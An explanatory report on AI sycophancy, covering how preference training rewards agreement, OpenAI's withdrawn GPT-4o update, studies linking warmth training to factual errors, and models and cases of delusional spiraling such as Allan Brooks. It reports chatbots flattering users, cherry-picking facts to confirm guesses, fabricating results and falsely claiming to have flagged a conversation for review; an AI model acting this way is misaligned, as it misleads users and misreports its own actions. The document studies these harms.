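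Treating a computer socially can change how people act towards it as well as how they rate it. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, another 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, people helped a computer that had helped them earlier more than they helped a different one, and they worked longer and better for it.

The comparison with people has limits, however. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants exchange typed messages with a scripted program. Participants who thought they were talking to a person made much more effort to build a relationship than those who knew it was a computer. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and found that people were no longer polite to desktop computers. Heyselaar suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new.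 Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation, so this result doesn't show that people will stop responding to chatbots socially, but the 1990s results can't be taken for granted either.

### When feelings help

Feelings often carry good information. Unease about a contract may reflect a clause the reader noticed but hasn't thought through, and someone who ignored all such feelings would have to work everything out from the beginning. Gasper and Spencer add that the mental shortcuts people use in a good mood are efficient and usually work well. Sad people do worse on some tasks. For example, they are more prone to anchoring, which means shifting an estimate towards a number they have just considered.

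Good moods also help people come up with ideas. Three meta-analyses found that people in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral one, with average effects of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.52 standard deviations. An encouraging tone may therefore be more suitable for brainstorming than for preparing a tax return.

Researchers have tested emotional design most directly in learning materials. In *Emotional design in multimedia learning* (2012), Um, Plass and colleagues gave 118 college students a computer lesson on immunisation. One version used warm colours and rounded shapes with faces, and the other was plain. The emotional version improved students' comprehension and their ability to apply what they had learned, and made the lesson seem easier.

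In their meta-analysis *How effective is emotional design?*, Brom, Stárková and D'Mello (2018) combined studies of lessons that used pleasant colours or human-like faces. Memory, understanding and the ability to apply the material each improved by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Motivation improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and enjoyment by less. Since learning improved more than enjoyment did, good feelings may not be the main reason for the learning gains. A face drawn on a virus, for example, can also help by drawing the learner's eye to the part of the diagram that matters.

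These lessons were accurate, so learning more from them was helpful. If the café owner's assistant leaves out the cost of ingredients, a more memorable explanation will only make the mistake stick in the owner's mind.

### What to expect from a cheerful assistant

Much of this research suggests that a warm reply would make the café owner less careful. The owner may take the pleasant feeling as a sign that the forecast is sound, see less risk in the plan because they like it more, and not notice that the argument for month three is weak. Praise may also raise their opinion of their own planning and of the assistant.

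The predictions conflict when the owner has come to the assistant specifically to check the numbers. A compliment should make the checking less thorough if a good mood signals that all is well, but more thorough if a good mood encourages whatever the person is already doing. The learning studies are another reason to expect some benefit, since a warm, accurate correction may be easier to understand and remember. An owner who distrusts flattery might also examine the reply more closely because of the compliment.

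All of these effects may be small. Most of the mood experiments used films or vivid memories, which affect mood much more than a chatbot saying "Great question!" Gasper and Spencer cite a meta-analysis of creativity research in which mild moods had weaker effects than moderate ones. Even effects that replicate are on average about half their original size, according to FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a catalogue of repeated studies in social science.

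The mood experiments also differ from a chat because the feeling usually came from something unrelated to the argument, whereas an assistant's compliment is often about the plan being discussed. Experiments like Sun and Wang's, which had 224 participants, are therefore a more direct test.

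## Why do AI products become warm, and does warmth make them less accurate?

A friendly assistant could mislead the café owner by making the owner less careful, or because the training that made it friendly also made its forecasts worse. Researchers can test the second possibility without human participants by asking a model the same questions before and after making it warmer.

Some developers train their models to be friendly on purpose. In other models, friendliness and a tendency to agree with users are side effects of training on responses people prefer.

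### How ratings reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it scores, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them.

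People can't rate every reply, so developers usually train a second program, a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick one. From these choices, the reward model learns to score each reply so that the difference *d* between two scores predicts how often raters prefer the first. In the most common formula, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so equal scores mean an even split.

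Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects a model's replies when raters slightly favour agreement. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

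Suppose the assistant would wrongly confirm the café owner's forecast 30% of the time before this stage and correct it otherwise, and raters prefer the confirming reply in 60% of comparisons. The two replies' scores then differ by about 0.41. The assistant confirms the forecast 39% of the time with β at 1 and 76% of the time with β at 5, which is more often than raters preferred the confirming reply.

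By the same formula, training makes the assistant correct people more if raters prefer corrections. Training changes very little if the model was almost always right to begin with. The direction of the change depends on which replies raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

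Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn this, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated many replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A developer who trains heavily on such scores would therefore make the model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions, even though the scores favor corrections on most.

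Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, though they haven't tested this. A thumbs-up button collects ratings this way, so the café owner who forgot the ingredients also rates the reply about them.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

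OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

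Users noticed within days. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reported complaints that the chatbot was sucking up to them. OpenAI described more serious behaviour, saying the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

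Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because those users had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision, and says it will test for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

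OpenAI's account is unusually detailed for a company, but it leaves the cause uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up signal. It also says little about commercial goals beyond saying that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns". According to The Decoder, which summarises a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. A version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because its users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

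Choosing between versions of a product by how often people return can have much the same effect as training on ratings. If people return more often to a version that agrees with them, the company will keep that version, even if nobody meant to reward agreement.

The April update can't be the full explanation either. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

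The commercial reasons to please users remained. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way were not noticeably better at science or reasoning. Newsday reported that in December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo asking for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. ChatGPT then missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). These reports show why a company would keep optimising for what users like, though they don't show that later versions were sycophantic.

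### Training a personality on purpose

Developers increasingly shape an assistant's manner directly, a practice they call character training or persona training. They may fine-tune the model (train it further) on replies in the style they want, use human ratings, or have a model revise its replies to fit written principles. The training makes the assistant more playful or more formal, for example, rather than having it play a fictional character. OpenAI also responded to the 2025 complaints by promising a choice of default personalities.

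All of this assumes that developers can change a model's style without changing its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The paper, the final version of their 2025 preprint, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users shared publicly. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies as if they came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while keeping every fact, and they checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new versions seemed warmer. The training did not reward the models for agreeing with users, so any increase in sycophancy did not come from new ratings.

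Both versions of each model answered questions on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). Each set supplied 500 questions except Disinfo, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two human raters 90% and 86% of the time.

The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this is a large increase.

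When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, one original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified American documents supported the escape. Coughing does not stop a heart attack, but in an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model called it "fascinating" that coughing can bring relief during one.

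### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers also added personal statements to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness did not change the gap significantly.

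In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. This raised the original models' error rate too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sycophancy explains only part of that gap. In the preprint's detailed analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user stated no belief, which leaves about 3.4 points for their greater tendency to agree with a false belief.

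The averages hide large differences between models. These are the extra errors of each warm model in the preprint, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
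| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

When people were sad, the gap grew much wider in the two Llama models and Qwen-32B but narrowed in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, although the averages for the four question sets are only 4.9 to 8.6. The larger range seems to describe the worst combinations of model and situation. Of the 90 combinations of model, personal statement and belief in the preprint, only about a third have a gap above 10 points, and nearly all of those are from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. For GPT-4o, the most capable of the five models, the gap is about 2 to 8 points. Seven points is a better summary for a plain question, but the University of Oxford repeated "between 10 and 30 percentage points" without qualification in its press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*.

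### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to affect only some kinds of question, though nobody knows exactly which features of a question matter.

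Differences in length explained little of the effect. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important check was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the warmth from the warm rewrites, then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models did between 3 points worse and 13 points better than the original models, depending on the model and the situation. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that training on these conversations is not harmful in itself, at least for larger models. It is less conclusive for GPT-4o, because its cold version was unstable in training and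 needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step).

Finally, the researchers instructed the unmodified models to be warm. Accuracy often fell, but less consistently. In the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4 accuracy points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when a user who was sad, angry or under pressure also stated a false belief.

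Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that real products may use more sophisticated training, and that people may rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question. But they expect many makers of companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs. All five models date from 2024, which seriously limits how far the results apply to the assistants of late 2026.

### A challenge from a second team

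Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the *Nature* study wrongly attributes the drop in accuracy to warmth. They built a larger training set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models on it (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1). One version of the data had warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies, and another kept the original replies, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues didn't include.

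The neutral training lowered accuracy about as much as the warm training did. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about 7 points on TriviaQA, 7 on TruthfulQA and 5 on MedQA after neutral training, and by about 7, 6 and 5 after warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training text (long, casual chats) and the test (short factual questions).

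This is compatible with the cold fine-tuning result, though the two seem to conflict. The cold models had at least 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Fine-tuning may damage small models more easily. Ibrahim and colleagues never made a cold version of Llama-8B, the one model that lost general knowledge, so they can't rule out that fine-tuning itself, rather than warmth, caused the loss.

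Shi and colleagues' other results don't entirely rule out warmth as a cause of lower accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its score on the trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. Distribution shift can't be the reason, because there was no training. The same instruction raised Llama's maths score from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning.

They also trained the three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Most of the damage disappeared, as one would expect if the mismatch had caused it. But the versions trained to be warm on every subject still became less honest on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27%. When the training examples were warm only for emotional support, and direct, firm or professional for other subjects, Llama's score fell only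 to 42%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 51%.

In this study, emotional messages made the models more honest in all six configurations tested, but worse at medical reasoning in five. The untrained Llama sometimes responded to a medical question that expressed distress by recommending crisis support instead of answering it.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

A warm reply can be accurate, as the café example showed. The evidence suggests that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy comes from how developers make models warm, and that it varies widely between models.

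Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from people to give up accuracy for warmth. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to sound like a close friend may do the same. Raters who prefer warmth to correctness would reinforce these habits. If that is right, it should help to train models on better examples, and the researchers propose using people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

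Other 2026 studies find that the link isn't fixed. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters who were more or less agreeable, and found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models, sometimes strongly, but not in the other four. One of those four agreed with the user every time, whatever character it played. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a training method based on disagreeable personas made models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Safety there concerned harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that a model can become warmer without making more factual mistakes.

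Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model forms its answer. Disabling these heads made the model much less sycophantic and left its factual accuracy largely intact. Agreeing with the user is therefore at least partly separate from knowing the facts, although the researchers weren't studying warmth.

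So far, though, no method reliably makes a model both warm and accurate. The best of Shi and colleagues' instructions told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, which protected its maths performance and produced its highest trivia score. But on a test designed to provoke sycophancy, no instruction they tried brought the rate below 89% in GPT-4o-mini or 77% in Llama. Adapting the tone to the subject also raised empathy less reliably than training for warmth everywhere. They also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, in a single run on one small model, which became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

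None of these experiments tested whether making a leading assistant of late 2026 warmer changes its accuracy, and results from older models may not carry over. The choice of test also affects the results. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study of ten models in medical conversations where users applied growing pressure. The study ranked the models differently from an earlier sycophancy test. The review recommends that developers who change a model's persona test its accuracy and its agreement with false beliefs at the same time, in the subject where people will use it.

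## Can agreeable answers make people surer without giving them new evidence?

An assistant can mislead the café owner using only true facts. Suppose it answers the question about month three by describing three real cafés that broke even that quickly, chosen because they match the forecast. The owner will probably feel surer, but the assistant could have found three such cafés whether or not the forecast was sound. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how answers like this affect a perfectly logical user, then tested them on people.

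### How fitted examples raise confidence

Their logical user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Under this rule, evidence supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely.

Suppose a user is trying to discover the rule behind a set of number triples and thinks two rules are equally likely. One is "even numbers", which is the true rule and fits 1,000 triples in the game. The other is "even numbers rising by two", which fits only 20 of those. The user guesses "rising by two", and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as an example. A random draw would produce 8-10-12 one time in 20 if the narrow rule were true, but one time in 1,000 if the broad rule were. The example therefore seems to favour the narrow rule by 50 to 1, and the user's belief in it rises from 50% to 50/51, or about 98%. A second fitting example raises it to 99.96%.

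The user mistakenly treats 8-10-12 as a random draw. The assistant chose it to fit the user's guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so it is not evidence for either rule. A random even triple would contradict the guess 98% of the time, and the user would then drop it at once.

If 1,000 such users split evenly between the narrow rule and the broad one, the assistant gives each an example that fits their guess. All 500 who guessed the narrow rule become 98% sure of it. Of the 500 who guessed the broad rule, 10 get a triple that rises by two by chance, and they also become 98% sure of the narrow rule. The other 490 get a triple that rules out the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is (510 × 50/51) ÷ 1,000, which is exactly 50%. The users have learned nothing as a group, although each is now almost or completely certain. If the assistant had given everyone random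 even triples, about 980 would have rejected the wrong rule.

The average stays the same however many rules the user is considering. We write p(h) for the user's belief in rule h, and p(d|h) for the chance of drawing example d if h is true.

1. After seeing d, the user's belief in h becomes p(d|h)p(h)/p(d), where p(d) is the sum of p(d|h)p(h) over all the rules.
2. The user voices each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the assistant draws an example to fit. The chance that the assistant offers d is therefore the same sum, p(d).
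3. To average the new belief over all possible examples, multiply it by p(d) for each example and add up the results. The p(d) cancels, which leaves the sum of p(d|h)p(h).
4. The chances p(d|h) add up to one, so the total is p(h), the belief the user started with.

An unbiased assistant draws its examples from the world instead, so p(d) no longer cancels. With enough examples, the user settles on the true rule, as long as it was one of the rules they were considering.

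In a long conversation, a user who keeps offering the same guess gets more and more examples that fit it, and grows surer each time. This can happen without confirmation bias, because the user is reasoning correctly from a false assumption about where the examples come from.

### The number game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. They recruited 557 people online to play three rounds with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, participants saw a triple, starting with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then supplied the next triple, following different instructions in each of five groups.

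| Chatbot | Instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Use a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Choose even triples that break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant enthusiastically, with no guidance on triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Choose even triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the game, with no guidance on triples | 5.9% |

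Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Most participants in every group were wrong, so losing confidence was usually an improvement.

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot, which is the clearest result on discovery. The other comparisons are weaker. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant, and the gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent, but they counted any gap under 11.9 percentage points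 as equivalent, a margin larger than either group's discovery rate.

The disconfirming chatbot may have helped so little because one counterexample still fits many wrong guesses. The paper's example, 2-8-14, rules out "rising by two" but fits "even numbers rising in equal steps". A random triple would usually fit neither.

Dropout was also uneven. Final confidence ratings are missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group. If most of the people who left were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even if 16% of the random group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

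The agreeable chatbot's group did no worse at finding the rule than the default group, which suggests that the choice of examples held people back more than flattery did. The experiment doesn't show why the default chatbot chose unhelpful examples. It may have learned from human ratings that agreement pleases people, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify that guess. The default chatbot's examples were worse than random ones, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better alone.

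### When agreement feeds on itself

Participants in the number game who settled on too narrow a rule were at least partly right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a longer conversation could make someone certain of a false claim.

Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts undecided. In each round the user voices one of the claims, more often the one they currently believe. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it says whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes that every reply is impartial. A single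 reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, but the user passes 99% confidence once one side is ahead by twelve replies.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when even one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened half the time when all of them were. Fully sycophantic replies contained no information about the world, so half the users ended up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood, depending on which opinions they voiced early on. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, led users to become sure of the false claim less often at every level.

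The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid the chatbot from inventing facts. Spirals became less common but didn't stop, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. With the model's settings, at least one of the two facts supports the wrong conclusion 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually find one to tell a mistaken user. An impartial chatbot would mention such a fact only 40% of the time.

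The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out from the conversation how sycophantic the chatbot was. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the replies. With both remedies together, the risk was still raised once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Cherry-picked facts misled the warned user more than made-up ones did, probably because cherry-picking is harder to detect.

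The results on spiralling come from simulations, and the exact rates depend on the settings, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls this work a "formal mathematical proof". Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people will be too. Their argument is persuasive for someone who relies on the chatbot alone, but the simulated user never asks a friend, reads a newspaper or loses interest and stops. Those habits may protect people better than perfect logic does.

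It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues' (2025) estimate of 50 to 70% for leading chatbots. But Batista and Griffiths report that in the same study, chatbots switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, so much of the agreement may have been harmless.

### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

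Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for years. He thought of it as an enhanced search engine, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. His view was close to the simulated user's assumption that every reply is impartial.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025, a week after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot called this "incredibly insightful". It soon told him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics, which they called chronoarithmics, and then that he had broken the encryption protecting banks and governments. At its urging, Brooks wrote to the Canadian police and the US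 National Security Agency. The conversation took 300 hours over about three weeks and ran to more than a million words, according to Fortune China (2025).

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times, Futurism reports, and when he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He told the chatbot that it had become a "hype man". Like the forewarned user in the simulation, he suspected sycophancy and went on believing. Asking ChatGPT couldn't settle his doubts, because ChatGPT was the source he was trying to check.

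Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May he described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the odds that it was real at close to zero. He spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots before he accepted that the theory was worthless. Gemini's answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the first was conditional, but only the second addressed how likely the theory was to be real.

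Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later applied OpenAI's safety tools to a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the transcripts also show ChatGPT assuring Brooks, when he tried to complain, that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

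The case resembles the simulation but can't confirm it. ChatGPT fabricated test results as well as agreeing with Brooks, and by the second week he was barely eating or sleeping. Four friends he sent screenshots to early on also encouraged him. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The company called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

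Brooks now works for the Human Line Project, a support and campaign group. It had documented almost 300 cases of this kind, according to Chandra and colleagues. That number doesn't show how often such conversations cause delusions, because nobody knows how many other people have had similar conversations without harm, or how many of the 300 would have become deluded anyway.

### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

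A larger experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), had a more reassuring result. It gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others were matters of preference, such as how to divide $1,000 between savings and shares, or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without a chat and others after about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either ordinary or had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

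The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number chose numbers about one standard deviation higher, on average, than people who leaned lower. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only 10, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, the gap widened in one, a task about how much people would pay for coffee. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the chat.

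Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% thought the chatbot would push people further apart. The researchers had just answered survey questions about sycophancy, which may have encouraged that prediction.

With the extra instruction, 77% of the chatbot's considerations were supportive, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Choices ended up no further apart than with no chat at all, but each side became more convinced that the best choice lay in the direction it had first favoured. The difference between the two sides on this measure grew by 0.12 standard deviations, while with the ordinary chatbot it did not grow. Of the experiment's results, this one best fits Batista and Griffiths' prediction, because people became surer of their leanings while their choices stayed about where they would have been.

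The chatbot with the extra instruction was also more sycophantic than any model on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024.

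### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that an ordinary chatbot agrees too readily but still raises points people hadn't considered. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning. Choices also converged more in conversations where it raised more opposing points or stated more checkable facts, although those correlations don't prove cause. In the number game, by contrast, the confirming chatbot's examples could never contradict the participant's guess.

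Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for the flattery they expect, and support this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose one shopkeeper expects to sell 70 umbrellas next month, another in the same position expects to sell 30, and the assistant's honest estimate is 50. The assistant shades its answer by 10 towards each shopkeeper's view, telling the first 60 and the second 40. If both expect shading of 10, they can work out that the honest estimate is 50. If each then moves halfway towards it, their forecasts become 60 and 40, which halves the gap between them.

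If the assistant shades by 30 while they still expect 10, its answers are 80 and 20. They correct these to 70 and 30, which they already believed, so the gap stays the same. This matches the result for the chatbot with the extra instruction, which left choices about as far apart as having no chat did.

Some evidence supports this account. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among those who used it less often. Experience may have taught the regular users to discount praise, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

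The subject of the conversation could also matter. Participants had formed most of their leanings only moments earlier and had little at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement may do more harm when people's identities are involved, and cite work by Rathje and colleagues on politics and by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment differs from Chandra and colleagues' simulation mainly in what it measured. The experiment measured the average effect of a three-minute chat, while the simulation counted extreme outcomes over 100 rounds, with each reply influencing what the user said next. An assistant could slightly improve most people's decisions and still lead one user in a thousand into a delusion after weeks of conversation. That rate would mean a million people among a billion users, but an experiment with 1,510 people and three-minute chats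 would have almost no chance of detecting it.

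## Is it the tone or the content of a reply that moves people?

When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot to be more sycophantic, it flattered people more and also took their side more often, so we can't tell from the instruction alone which change mattered. Most studies of sycophancy have this problem. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots, people rated a highly sycophantic chatbot much higher than a less sycophantic one on both uncritical agreement (by 2.17 standard deviations) and obsequiousness (by 1.85). *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, notes that researchers have rarely separated what a sycophantic system says from how it says it.

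Some users distinguish between a reply's tone and its content. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating rather than harmful, and were more worried about unconditional agreement. People who post complaints on Reddit aren't typical users, but the experiments that vary tone and agreement separately mostly support their view.

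### Advice about a quarrel

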